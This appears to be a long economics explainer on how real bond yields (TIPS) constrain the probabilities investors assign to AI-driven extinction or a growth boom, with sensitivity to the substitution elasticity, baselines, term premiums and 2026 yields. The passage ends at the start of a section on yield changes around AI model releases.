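Extra saving and safer debt only widen the range of implied probabilities, which an observer can still calculate if they can bound the size of both effects. New goods make it impossible to infer the probability of growth from yields if they keep m at 1, but the probability of extinction can still be inferred. If AI might make bondholders poorer, low yields no longer imply a low probability of either growth or extinction. Better measurement of the yield or the baseline would not fix this, because investors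 who expect both extinction and impoverishment can produce exactly the same yield as investors who expect neither.

How well this defends a very short timeline depends on what the forecaster expects to happen to survivors. With γ at 2, a one-in-six chance that AI halves bondholders' consumption would offset the effect of a 50% chance of extinction on yields, whatever the horizon. If halved consumption is the worst that surviving bondholders face, it can offset at most a 75% chance of extinction, even if it happens in every future they survive. A forecaster who is 90% sure of extinction within ten years would have to argue that bondholders either expect much worse losses if they survive or don't share the forecast.

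## How the substitution elasticity and the date of arrival change the answer

Once an observer accepts the inversion formula and chooses an AI component, the only unknown left is m, the relative marginal utility. If AI causes extinction, m is zero. After an AI boom, m depends on the date of arrival, which determines how much richer people are when the bond matures, and on γ, the inverse of the substitution elasticity, which determines how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them.

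### Years of fast growth before maturity

Suppose transformative AI raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. Each year of fast growth then leaves people 1.30 ÷ 1.018, or 1.277, times as rich as they would otherwise have been. If it runs for n years before the bond matures,

m = 1.277^(−γn)

Only the product of γ and n matters here, so doubling γ has the same effect as doubling the time between the start of the boom and the bond's maturity. The table shows the probability implied by an AI component of one percentage point in the yield on a 30-year bond.

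| What happens before maturity | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years of fast growth | none fits | 67% | 42% |
| 5 years | 57% | 37% | 28% |
| 10 years | 37% | 28% | 26% |
| 20 years | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| A boom equally likely to start at any time in the 30 years | 35% | 30% | 28% |
| Extinction at any time | 26% | 26% | 26% |

The top left cell gives an implied probability of 119%, which is impossible. Two years of fast growth make people 63% richer, but with γ at 0.5 they still value an extra unit of consumption 78% as much as before, so even certain fast growth could not explain a full percentage point of yield. To explain a full point, fast growth has to last at least 1.2 years if γ is 1 and about 2.5 years if γ is 0.5.

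Once γ times n reaches 10, the implied probability is within a tenth of its minimum. A slower boom has to last longer to bring the probability that low. Ten years of growth at 10% a year have about the same effect as three years at 30%, and give an implied probability of 48% when γ is 1.

Investors don't know the arrival date, so the right m is an average over the dates they consider possible. If they think every date within the 30 years is equally likely, γ has only a modest effect on the implied probability. The effect is larger if they expect any boom to come in the bond's last decade, in which case the implied probabilities are 61%, 41% and 33%.

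The elasticity doesn't affect the result for extinction, because nobody is left to get richer. The date doesn't affect it either, since a bond that matures a day after extinction is as worthless as one that matures 29 years after. Even if extinction is only a modest share of the risk, it makes the other results less extreme. With a 15% share, the 119% in the top left cell becomes 78%.

Changing the elasticity therefore does little to reconcile short timelines with a low 30-year yield. A boom that starts within ten years would run for at least twenty before the bond matures, and by then m is small for any γ in the table. The elasticity matters more for the ten-year yield. In the earlier example, where γ was 1, a 50% chance of a boom within five years raised that yield by 5.4 points. The rise would be 6.6 points if γ were 2, 3.5 if it were 0.5, and only 1.7 if it were 0.2. In that last case,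 the yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would imply a baseline of about −0.1%, which is quite believable.

### Estimates of the elasticity

The usual range for the elasticity, 0.2 to 2, partly reflects a difference between fields. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomics papers often set it below one, while asset pricing papers typically set it above one.

One reason for the higher values is that they let good news about growth raise share prices. In the share-price formula given earlier, with ρ at 2%, a rise in growth from 1% to 2% lifts the dividend multiple from 67 to 100 if γ is 0.5 but lowers it from 33 to 25 if γ is 2. (One sentence in the November 2023 paper has this the wrong way round, although the example that follows it is correct.)

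That example is an estimate of 0.1 from a study of mortgages by Best and colleagues (2020). The interest rate on a mortgage can jump when the loan passes a certain fraction of the house's value. A borrower just above the threshold can avoid the higher rate by putting in more of their own money today, so the number who do this is evidence of how willing people are to give up consumption now for more later. An elasticity of 0.1 means they are very unwilling, and it puts γ at 10. A single year of 30% growth would then reduce m to 0.09, and the date of arrival would hardly matter.

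Chow and colleagues also estimate γ from the same data they use to show that expected growth raises real rates. They regress a country's ten-year real yield on the growth that professional forecasters expect over the next ten years. If the Ramsey rule described every country and nothing else moved both variables, the slope would equal γ. They run the regression on inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries and on the larger sample built from nominal yields, correcting both for default risk.

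Because that correction is imprecise, they trust changes in yields more than levels. In each pair of slopes in the table, the first is for expected consumption growth and the second is for expected GDP growth. R² is the share of the variation in yield changes that the regression accounts for.

| Change measured over | Slopes, inflation-linked bonds | Slopes, nominal yields minus inflation forecasts | R² |
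|---|---|---|---|
| One survey to the next | 0.50, 0.99 | 0.23, 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Two years | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Five years | 0.63, 0.40 | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The average of the twelve slopes is 0.53, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.9. That elasticity is close to the values used in asset pricing and nearly twenty times the mortgage estimate. All twelve slopes are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Chow and colleagues say they don't put much weight on any particular estimate.

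Expected growth accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in yield changes. A low R² doesn't make the slope wrong, but it leaves a lot of room for other influences on yields that also affect growth forecasts. When a central bank raises rates, for instance, yields go up while forecasters may expect slower growth, which makes the slope smaller than γ. Random errors in the growth forecasts also make the slope smaller. A surge in firms' investment demand could make it larger by raising both yields and expected growth.

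The forecasts are also biased. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) analyses surveys from the same source, also covering 89 countries, and finds that forecasters tend to revise their expectations too much at horizons of two years or more. The overreaction is largest for the average of years six to ten, at more than twice its size at five years. Those years make up about half of the ten-year growth forecast in the yield regressions.

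Whether this distorts the estimate of γ depends on what bond investors believe. If they don't share the forecasters' overreaction, their expectations change by less than the survey suggests, and the estimated slope is too small. If a typical forecast revision were twice as large as the change in investors' expectations, the average slope of 0.53 would imply a γ of about 1.06. If investors overreact in the same way, no correction is needed, because yields depend on what investors expect even when they are wrong.

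All of these estimates come from small changes in growth. Chow and colleagues drop observations where the long-term growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to limit the influence of outliers. An AI boom would raise growth by 28 percentage points, and γ might be different for people who had become that rich.

The regressions are still more relevant than the mortgage evidence, because they measure how national yields respond to expected growth. Since several of the likely biases make the slope too small, a γ of 1 is a reasonable central value, with 0.5 and 2 as alternatives. A γ of 0.2, which would most help defenders of short timelines, matches only the lowest of the twelve slopes.

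### The effect on the baseline

The elasticity has a larger effect through the baseline, if the observer takes the baseline from the Ramsey rule. With ρ at 1% and growth at 1.8%, ρ + γg is

- 1.9% if γ is 0.5,
- 2.8% if γ is 1,
- 4.6% if γ is 2.

The highest and lowest of these differ by 2.7 percentage points. On a 30-year bond, that gap is equivalent to raising the probability of extinction from zero to 56%. Moving γ from 0.5 to 2 in the first table changes the implied probability by only 11 percentage points when fast growth lasts ten years.

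All three baselines are above the 30-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, so none of them gives a positive probability for that date. The 2.75% yield that Halperin quoted in March 2026 exceeds only the lowest baseline, so whether it implies a positive probability depends on γ. With γ at 0.5, the AI component would be 0.85 points, which implies a 23% chance of extinction or a 32% chance of a boom that starts ten years before maturity. The component is slightly negative with γ at 1 and −1.85 points with γ at 2, and no probability is consistent with either value.

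Changing ρ can bring the baseline to 1.6% without any AI component, but a higher γ requires a negative ρ. The required ρ would have to be 0.7% if γ is 0.5, −0.2% if γ is 1 and −2% if γ is 2. A negative ρ means that people prefer consumption later to the same consumption now, even though they might not live to enjoy it. Economists call the difficulty of explaining low safe rates with a high γ the risk-free rate puzzle. At the γ of 10 that the mortgage estimate implies, the rule gives a baseline of 19%, and no plausible ρ would bring that down to 1.6%.

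The regressions on levels, which Chow and colleagues trust less, point to a similar problem. Their fitted lines have constants of about −2%, whereas the simple Ramsey rule has a positive ρ. For a country with expected growth of 1.8%, the lines fitted to inflation-linked bonds give a ten-year real yield of about −1%. Saving against personal misfortune can lower the constant without affecting the slope, so the negative constants don't refute the consumption-smoothing argument, but they do mean that the slope alone can't provide a baseline.

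A high γ also magnifies errors about ordinary growth. Suppose investors expect AI to add half a percentage point a year to growth without ever becoming transformative. That raises the true baseline by a quarter of a point if γ is 0.5 and by a full point if γ is 2. In the second case, an observer who overlooks the change would attribute the full point to transformative AI and infer a 26% chance of extinction. Estimating the baseline from market data avoids having to choose γ for this step, but the observer still has to separate ordinary growth from transformative AI.

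When γ is high, the probability hardly depends on the date of arrival, but the theoretical baseline is very sensitive to expected growth. A low γ makes the baseline more stable, but the observer then has to know how long a boom would last before the bond matures.

### Elasticity and risk aversion

Power utility uses a single parameter, γ, for both dislike of uneven consumption over time and dislike of risk. But someone might happily accept a lean decade before a rich one and still pay a lot to insure their house. Recursive preferences (Weil 1989; Epstein and Zin 1991) use a separate parameter for each attitude, so economists can combine a high substitution elasticity with high risk aversion, which power utility rules out. Andrews and Farboodi, for example, interpret their results using power utility with a risk aversion of 2, which fixes the elasticity at 0.5.

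Chow and colleagues cite Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2023), who show that under recursive preferences the elasticity, suitably defined, still determines how the real rate responds to consumption growth. Chow and colleagues add that the effect of extinction risk is also the same under these preferences. But a small chance of a boom makes the future riskier as well as richer on average, so risk aversion also affects the real rate.

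A model with only two dates, today and the bond's maturity, shows how much. Let α (alpha) be risk aversion, while γ remains the inverse of the elasticity. R is again how many times richer a boom makes people. Let K be the certain level of consumption that people would accept in place of the gamble, as a multiple of what they would consume without AI:

K = [1 − p + pR^(1−α)]^(1 ÷ (1−α))

The relation between beliefs and the AI component becomes

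e^(−ΔT) = K^(α−γ) × [1 − p(1 − R^(−α))]

If α equals γ, the first factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the original. If α is larger than γ, the first factor raises the bond's price and lowers its yield. The table shows how a 25% chance of a boom that runs for ten years before maturity changes a 30-year yield.

| γ | Risk aversion (α) | Effect on the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.65 points |
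| 0.5 | 2 | −0.35 points |
| 1 | 1 | +0.86 points |
| 1 | 2 | +0.09 points |
| 2 | 2 | +0.95 points |
| 2 | 10 | +0.11 points |

Very risk-averse people plan mostly for the future in which the boom doesn't happen, so a chance of riches does little to discourage them from saving. If they also have a high elasticity, they don't much mind consuming less now, and they buy more bonds to protect themselves in case the boom doesn't come. With γ at 0.5 and α at 2, a possible boom keeps the yield below its baseline unless investors are more than about 97% sure of it. If they are certain, risk no longer matters and the yield rises by 4.1 points, as it would under power utility with the same elasticity.

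This is a serious difficulty for anyone who uses low yields as evidence against a boom, because asset-pricing models often combine a high elasticity with higher risk aversion. The two-date model is crude because it leaves out what people learn and how they adjust between the dates, but it shows that an estimate of the elasticity isn't enough to determine m once the two attitudes are separate. If people treat extinction as an end to their future instead of a future with very low consumption, a 25% chance of it raises the 30-year yield by 0.96 percentage points whatever γ and α are.

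### Dating arrival from one yield

An observer can't infer from a single yield when investors expect transformative AI. Under power utility with γ = 1, a one-percentage-point AI component in a 30-year bond's yield is equally consistent with a 28% chance of a boom starting in 20 years and a 67% chance of one starting in 28 years.

According to the formula, the yield also contains no information about arrival after the bond matures. Investors who were certain that AI would arrive in year 31 would pay the same for a 30-year bond as investors who expected it never to arrive. The original post by Chow and colleagues therefore used yields on bonds of up to 50 years to argue about arrival within 30 to 50 years. Longer bonds extend the horizon, but a boom that starts two years before a 50-year bond matures would still barely affect its yield.

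The formula assumes that expecting AI does not change how much people consume before it arrives. But people who can borrow against future wealth or run down their capital may start spending earlier, which can raise rates well before the technology exists. The effect is much stronger in Maresca's 2025 model, where households compete for capital. With a 2.8% baseline, the extinction formula would convert that model's one-year rate of 16.34% into a 12% chance of arrival within a year. Without the competition, the same beliefs produce a rate of 3.07%, which would imply a chance of only 0.3%. An observer using the formula would therefore infer that AI is about to arrive, when the high rate comes from households competing to prepare for a later arrival.

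### Dating arrival from two yields

Two maturities contain more information, because together they give a forward rate, the rate investors can lock in today for a loan that starts in the future. Someone who buys a 30-year zero-coupon bond and sells an equal value of ten-year ones pays nothing today, makes a payment in year 10 and receives one in year 30. With continuous compounding, the forward rate for those twenty years is

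f = (30 × y₃₀ − 10 × y₁₀) ÷ 20

where y₃₀ and y₁₀ are the 30-year and ten-year yields. If they are 2.6% and 1.8%, the forward rate is 3.0%. The same formula applied to the AI components gives the AI component of the forward rate.

Suppose the AI component is 0.2 points at ten years and 1.0 point at 30 years. The forward component for years 10 to 30 is then (30 × 1.0 − 10 × 0.2) ÷ 20, or 1.4 points. If AI means extinction, the ten-year component implies a 2% chance of arrival by year 10 (1 − e^(−0.02)). The forward component implies that, if AI has not arrived by then, it has a 24% chance of arriving in the following twenty years (1 − e^(−0.28)). The arrival rate rises from 0.2% a year in the first decade to 1.4% a year afterwards. The 30-year yield alone would have given a 26% chance for the whole period, without showing that most of the risk comes after year 10.

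For a boom, the answer also depends on γ. The next table uses the same two components and assumes that arrival is equally likely at any date within each period.

| Type of transformative AI | Chance by year 10 | Chance in years 10 to 30, if not before |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 24% |
| Boom, γ = 2 | 2% | 27% |
| Boom, γ = 1 | 3% | 29% |
| Boom, γ = 0.5 | 5% | 36% |

In all four rows, most of the risk falls after year 10, but this depends on how arrivals are spread within each period. Suppose instead that investors see a 20% chance of a boom that starts exactly nine years from now and no chance of one at any other time. With γ at 1, the ten-year component is only 0.44 points, because people have had just one year to get richer when the bond matures. The thirty-year component is 0.74 points, because the boom has then run for 21 years. An observer who used the extinction formula would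 infer a 4% chance of arrival by year 10 and a 16% chance in the next twenty years. The total is about right, but all of it should fall before year 10.

Comparing two maturities provides a useful check. Under the extinction formula, the chance of arrival by year 30 can't be smaller than the chance by year 10, so the 30-year component must be at least a third of the ten-year one. Components of 1.0 point at ten years and 0.3 at 30 would imply a negative probability of arrival between years 10 and 30, so at least one of the baselines would have to be wrong or another mechanism would have to be affecting yields. Comparing maturities would reveal nothing about the date of arrival under the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, where the effect of AI is negative and small at every maturity.

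Forward rates also magnify errors in the 30-year baseline, so an error of half a percentage point changes the forward component by three quarters of a point. In the example above, the chance of extinction in the later period could then be anywhere from 12% to 35%. An error of the same size and direction in the ten-year baseline would offset a third of the change in the forward component, while one in the opposite direction would add to it.

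Economists often look at the five-year, five-year-forward rate, which is the rate for a five-year loan that starts in five years. Christensen and Rudebusch describe the real version as a simple first approximation to the long-run real rate, because most temporary disturbances should have faded by then. But it includes a term premium and a premium for how easily investors can trade the bonds, and both change over time. In the three-day periods around Federal Reserve meetings from 1997 to 2019, this forward yield on TIPS fell by an average of 0.61 basis points a day. Four statistical models that try to remove some or all of these premiums estimate that the short-term real rate investors expected over the same future years fell by only 0.13 to 0.26 basis points a day. The models may remove too much, but if they are roughly right, more than half of the fall in the forward yield around these meetings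 did not come from changes in expected short-term rates.

In May 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"* reported a five-year, five-year-forward real rate of about 2%, citing Bloomberg. That rate would imply a 5% chance of extinction between years 5 and 10 if the baseline for those years were 1%, and no chance if it were 2%. Premiums could easily account for that one-point difference. Investors may also overreact to news about the distant future, as Halperin and Mazlish find that professional forecasters do. Forward rates would then exaggerate changes in the outlook for later years, and the arrival date inferred from them would move more than the news justified.

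## The yield expected without AI, the term premium and the latest yields

Every probability worked out so far depends on a baseline, the yield investors would demand if they ignored AI. Nobody can observe this baseline, and an economist could defend 1%, 2% or 3%. On August 4, 2026, the 30-year TIPS yield was 2.96%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). With a 3% baseline, AI adds nothing to that yield. With a 2% baseline, the yield implies a 25% chance of extinction within 30 years, and with a 1% baseline, a 44% chance.

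Suppose investors assign no probability to transformative AI, but an observer sets the baseline half a percentage point too low. With m at 0, the inversion formula returns a 14% chance of transformative AI within 30 years (1 − e^(−0.15)) or a 5% chance within ten (1 − e^(−0.05)). Both results overstate the yearly arrival rate by half a percentage point, and the 30-year figure is larger because the error accumulates over more years. A baseline half a point too high gives −16% over 30 years and −5% over ten.

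The baseline yield usually comes from a theory of interest rates, an average of past yields, or an estimate of the neutral real rate.

### Theory and past yields

With γ at 1, ρ at 1% and growth of 1.8%, the Ramsey rule gives a baseline of 2.8%. This was well above the 30-year yield at the end of 2022, but by August 2026 the yield was 0.16 points above the baseline. That gap is the AI component, and it implies a 5% chance of extinction within 30 years. The ten-year yield was only 2.40%, so the same baseline implies a ten-year probability of −4%. The 30-year result is sensitive to γ, rising to 27% if γ is 0.5 and falling to −64% if γ is 2.

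A theoretical baseline has the advantage of not reflecting investors' beliefs about AI, provided the growth forecast behind it doesn't reflect them either. But with steady growth, the rule gives the same yield at every maturity. In August 2026 a 30-year bond yielded 0.56 percentage points more than a ten-year one, and the simple rule can't explain that gap without AI.

Using an average of past yields as the baseline avoids having to choose γ. YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* gives a long-term average of 0.99% for the ten-year yield as of July 2026. As a baseline for August, this average implies a 13% chance of extinction within ten years.

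But the result depends on which years go into the average. In FRED's annual figures for *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity*, the 20-year yield stayed between 1.97% and 2.36% from 2004 to 2009 and then fell to 1.19% in 2011. The yield on August 4, 2026 was 2.75%, which implies a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years if the baseline is the 2004–2009 average of 2.2%, and a 27% chance if the baseline is the 2011 yield.

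The average could reasonably leave out some of the low years. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, blames the Federal Reserve's bond purchases for pushing the 30-year yield down to −0.6% at the end of 2021, since the Fed bought a large part of a fairly small market. If that is right, and such purchases aren't expected to continue, the baseline should be higher than the full average. The average could also leave out the most recent years, because investors may already have been expecting transformative AI. An average that stops in 2019 avoids this problem but misses any other change in the baseline since then.

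Older yields also indicate how high real yields can go without AI. The ten-year real yield peaked at 4.41% in January 2000, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German site aktiencheck.de that takes the figure from Trading Economics. That is two percentage points higher than in August 2026, and it came when hardly any bond investors can have been worrying about transformative AI. TIPS were then only three years old, so part of that yield probably compensated buyers for holding an unfamiliar bond that was hard to sell. Even so, the yields of 2026 are not high enough to need AI as an explanation.

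### The neutral real rate

Central banks have their own baseline, called the neutral rate or r-star. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* defines it as the short-term real rate that economists expect when the economy is at full strength and inflation is stable. Nobody can observe it, so the best-known models, by Laubach and Williams and later Holston, Laubach and Williams, infer it from real GDP, inflation and the Fed's policy rate. Roughly speaking, if the economy weakens and inflation falls while the real policy rate is 2%, the neutral rate is probably below 2%.

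The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) compares six measures of r-star. One is a forward rate on TIPS for the ten years that begin ten years from now, and the other five come from models. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, gives another estimate from a model that covers several countries at once.

| Measure | Date | Neutral real rate |
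|---|---|---|
| Liberty Street Economics, United States | End of 2024 | 0.46% |
| Holston-Laubach-Williams model | Late 2025 | A little under 1% |
| Fed policymakers' median | March 2026 | 1.1% |
| St. Louis Fed, average of six measures | Late 2025 | 1.43% |
| TIPS forward rate, years 10 to 20 | Late 2025 | A little over 3% |

The policymakers' figure is their median longer-run policy rate of 3.1% minus the 2% inflation target. Hartley (2026), in *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest*, estimates the natural rate from surveys of market participants in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada, and finds that these estimates, like those from models, declined before the pandemic.

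Estimates also differ because they cover different periods. In August 2026 the San Francisco Fed (2026) published a medium-run neutral rate, which responds to temporary disturbances as well as lasting ones. It suggests that the Fed's policy is stimulating the economy. The policymakers' own long-run estimate suggests that policy is restraining the economy, since the policy range of 3.50% to 3.75% is about half a point above that estimate, according to Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026). Both could be right, but the long-run estimates matter more for a 30-year bond. A neutral rate that stays one point above its long-run level for five years adds half a point to the ten-year baseline but only 0.17 points to the 30-year one.

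The neutral rate can also change permanently. In the Liberty Street Economics model, the global rate fell from about 3% in the early 1990s to below zero after the financial crisis, then rose by about a percentage point after the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Government Bonds’ Shrinking Appeal Has Cost, New York Fed Says* (2026) reports that the New York Fed researchers mainly attribute the rise to the declining appeal of government bonds as safe assets that are easy to sell. If they are right, yields from the 2010s are about a percentage point too low to serve as today's baseline. An observer who used them would infer a 26% chance of extinction within 30 years, or 10% within ten years, even if expectations about AI had no effect on yields.

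Neutral rates, the short-term real rates that keep the economy stable, may already include some of the AI component. Suppose investors see a constant 0.5% chance of extinction each year. They save less, and both the neutral rate and the 30-year yield rise by half a point. Subtracting the neutral rate from the yield then gives an AI component of zero, although investors see a 14% chance of extinction within 30 years. The problem is smaller if they expect AI to arrive only after a decade or more, since today's short-term rate would then change little. It is worst for the forward rate in the last row of the table, which comes from the same TIPS yields that the observer wants to explain.

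### What else the yield on an indexed bond contains

A neutral rate is a short-term rate, so it is only the first part of the baseline for a long bond:

y₀ = average expected short-term real rate + real term premium + liquidity premium − value of the deflation floor

The first term is the average over the bond's whole life, without any AI component. The real term premium exists because future real rates are uncertain. Someone who buys a 30-year bond and has to sell it after five years may get a low price if rates have risen, so buyers usually want extra yield for taking that risk. The premium can be negative, for instance if long bonds tend to gain value in recessions, when their owners most need the money.

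The liquidity premium compensates buyers for the difficulty of selling TIPS quickly at a fair price, so TIPS yield more than an equally safe real bond that investors could trade easily. Richter counts $2.16 trillion of TIPS outstanding in July 2026, only 6.8% of marketable Treasury debt, and the Fed held more than a sixth of them.

Ordinary Treasury yields give a rough idea of the size of the liquidity premium on TIPS. The ordinary ten-year yield minus the ten-year TIPS yield is called breakeven inflation, the inflation rate at which the two bonds earn the same. It roughly equals expected inflation, plus whatever investors pay to avoid inflation risk, minus the liquidity premium. At an auction of ten-year TIPS on November 19, 2026, breakeven inflation was 2.15%, the lowest at such an auction since January 2021. *US-Anleihen* quotes David Enna, who writes the TIPS newsletter Tipswatch, as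 saying that 2.15% was very unlikely as a forecast of inflation and reflected that week's market turmoil. If investors expected 2.4% inflation and paid nothing to avoid inflation risk, the liquidity premium was 0.25 percentage points. An observer who mistook it for an AI component would infer a 2% chance of extinction within ten years. The same premium on a 30-year bond would imply a 7% chance within 30 years.

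The deflation floor, which guarantees holders at least their original principal at maturity, lowers the yield slightly. The floor is worth little on an older bond. If prices have risen by 25% since the Treasury issued it, they would have to fall by a fifth before the floor made any difference. The U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) explains that the official real yield curve uses the most recently auctioned TIPS, on which the floor is worth the most. Even if the floor added 0.5% to the price of a new ten-year bond, it would lower the yield by only 0.05 percentage points. On a new 30-year bond, the floor is worth almost nothing if inflation is normal over the bond's life.

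The official yields also differ from the zero-coupon yields in the formula. The Treasury publishes par yields, meaning the coupon rate at which a bond would sell for its face value. When long bonds yield more than short ones, a par yield is lower than the zero-coupon yield for the same maturity. Converting the August par yields to zero-coupon yields, and allowing for compounding, adds a little over 0.1 percentage points at 30 years and almost nothing at ten. The 20-year figure is less direct than the others because the Treasury stopped issuing 20-year TIPS in 2009 and now estimates that yield from a curve fitted to bonds of other maturities.

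### How economists estimate the premiums

The standard tool is a term-structure model, which explains yields at all maturities together. D'Amico, Kim and Wei built the best-known one for TIPS, and Kim, Walsh and Wei updated it in 2019. It assumes that a few unobserved factors, which change gradually over time, drive nominal yields, real yields and inflation. It also assumes that nobody can make a riskless profit, so a factor's effect on the 30-year yield follows from its effect on short-term rates and the reward investors demand for bearing its risk.

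Estimating the model means finding the factor behaviour and rewards that best fit actual nominal and TIPS yields, inflation and professional forecasts of short-term interest rates. The fitted model then gives the average short-term real rate that investors should expect over the next ten years. The rest of the ten-year real yield is the real term premium. TIPS also have their own factor, which captures movements in their yields that ordinary Treasuries and inflation can't explain. This factor identifies the liquidity premium, which D'Amico, Kim and Wei found was large when TIPS were new and again during the 2008 financial crisis.

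Separating the term premium from expected rates is hard because real rates drift so slowly that a few decades of data contain only one or two complete swings. A high 30-year yield is mostly term premium in a model where rates return quickly to their average, but mostly expected rates in a model where they stay high for decades, and both models can fit the same yields. Forecasts of short-term rates help to choose between them, but few forecasters look more than ten years ahead.

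In the St. Louis Fed's comparison, the TIPS forward rate, which includes premiums, was a little over 3% in late 2025, while the Holston-Laubach-Williams estimate, which excludes them, was a little under 1%. If that model is right about the 2030s and 2040s, more than two percentage points of the forward rate are premiums or an AI component, but if the forward rate is a good forecast, it contains neither. On a 30-year bond, a two-point difference in yield changes the implied probability of transformative AI by 45 percentage points. D'Amico, Kim and Wei's model usually gives the lowest neutral rate of the six measures, which allows for the largest premiums. The St. Louis Fed also cites Cho and Williams, who think premiums are a plausible reason why markets have predicted the neutral rate badly.

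A term-structure model can also count the effect of AI on yields as part of the term premium. Suppose bond investors think that, starting ten years from now, humanity will have a 1% chance of extinction each year. This adds 0.67 percentage points to the 30-year yield. If the forecasters in the survey ignore AI, they will not raise their predictions of short-term rates, and the model will count the extra yield as a higher term premium. An observer who subtracts that premium will conclude that investors see no risk, when they see an 18% chance of extinction within 30 years. So subtracting an estimated term premium is safe only if the forecasters and the bond investors agree about AI.

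### The yields of August 2026

The table below shows the probabilities implied by the Federal Reserve's TIPS yields for August 4, 2026: 2.40% at ten years, 2.75% at 20 and 2.96% at 30. It assumes a neutral rate of either 0.5%, close to the Liberty Street Economics figure, or 1.4%, close to the St. Louis Fed's average. Each premium is the term premium plus the liquidity premium, minus the value of the deflation floor. The assumed range, from zero to 1.5 percentage points, is deliberately wide. Each row uses the same premium at every maturity, but a reader who thinks premiums increase with maturity can take the ten-year figure from one row and the 30-year figure from a row further down.

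In the extinction columns, m is 0. In the boom columns, growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year, γ is 1, and the boom is equally likely to start at any time before the bond matures.

| Neutral rate + premiums = baseline | Extinction within 10 years | Extinction within 20 years | Extinction within 30 years | Boom within 10 years | Boom within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0 = 0.5% | 17% | 36% | 52% | 28% | 60% |
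| 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0% | 13% | 30% | 44% | 21% | 51% |
| 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5% | 9% | 22% | 35% | 14% | 41% |
| 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0% | 4% | 14% | 25% | 6% | 29% |
| 1.4 + 0 = 1.4% | 10% | 24% | 37% | 15% | 43% |
| 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9% | 5% | 16% | 27% | 8% | 32% |
| 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4% | 0% | 7% | 15% | 0% | 18% |
| 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9% | −5% | −3% | 2% | −8% | 2% |

As before, a negative number means the baseline is higher than the observed yield. Using zero-coupon yields would raise the 30-year extinction figures by two to four percentage points and leave the ten-year figures almost unchanged.

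Each figure is an upper limit on the probability, assuming the true baseline is at least as high as the one in that row. In every row, the chance of extinction is at most 17% within ten years and 52% within 30, and the chance of a boom is at most 28% within ten years and 60% within 30. The ten-year limit for a boom is the least firm, because it rises to 41% if γ is 0.5.

A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years therefore doesn't fit any row of the table, whether the AI causes extinction or a boom. It would fit the August yield only if the ten-year baseline were −4.5% for extinction, or −1.4% for a boom with γ at 1. Even with a neutral rate of 0.5%, the premiums would have to total about −5 percentage points for extinction or −1.9 for the boom. A liquidity premium raises the yield, so the term premium would have to be even more negative than that total.

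Many milder beliefs pass in some rows and fail in others. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years passes at the two lowest baselines and narrowly fails at 1.4%. A 30% chance within 30 years passes in four of the eight rows. A 10% chance within 30 years passes in seven and fails only when the neutral rate and the premiums are both at the top of their ranges.

No row excludes a 1% chance of extinction within 30 years. At ten years, the highest baseline excludes every probability, including zero, so it can't be right for that maturity unless something else is lowering the yield. The other seven baselines all allow a probability of zero.

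All eight 30-year figures are positive, but this doesn't show that investors give transformative AI any chance. The lowest figure is positive only because the premiums in the table stop at 1.5 points. With a neutral rate of 1.4%, a premium of 1.56 points accounts for the whole 30-year yield, and the estimates of the neutral rate don't rule out a premium of that size.

British index-linked yields are hard to add to this table because the bonds follow the Retail Prices Index, which has usually risen faster than consumer prices. A British yield therefore understates the return over consumer inflation, and adding it would also require estimating by how much.

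### Three ways to read a rise in yields

By November 23, 2026, the ten-year yield had risen to 2.78% and the 30-year yield to 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen*. The lowest baseline in the table now allows a 20% chance of extinction within ten years, up from 17%, and a 55% chance within 30 years. At the highest baseline, the ten-year probability is still negative, at −1%, and the 30-year probability rises from 2% to 8%.

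These updates keep the baseline at its August level, which treats the whole rise in yields as a change in beliefs about AI. If the implied probabilities were zero in August, the increases of 0.38 and 0.23 points since then would mean a 4% chance of extinction within ten years and a 7% chance within 30. If yields rose instead because the expected path of short-term real rates moved, the baseline rose with them and the implied probability did not change. Traders were putting about a 95% chance on a Fed rate increase in December. The implied probability is also unchanged if investors wanted a larger premium for holding long or illiquid bonds.

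The difference between these readings matters even over a few days. The ten-year yield rose from 2.63% on November 6 to 2.92% on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). If the baseline stayed fixed, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years by nearly three percentage points in ten days. If their beliefs about AI stayed fixed, the baseline would have risen by 0.29 points, more than a 2% chance of extinction within ten years could add to the yield.

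## What yield changes around AI model releases imply

When yields rise over a single week, the cause could be investors changing their minds about AI or a shift in the baseline, and yields alone don't show which. Averaging over many dates on which investors learned something about AI reduces this problem. Unless other news tends to arrive at the same time, the baseline will rise around some of these dates and fall around others, so the average will mostly reflect AI. Andrews and Farboodi use this idea in the July 2026 version of their paper. They need to know only that the baseline doesn't systematically move when AI companies release new models, not what its level is.

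### The releases and the tests

They use the dates of 30 flagship model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these companies because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two models' answers.

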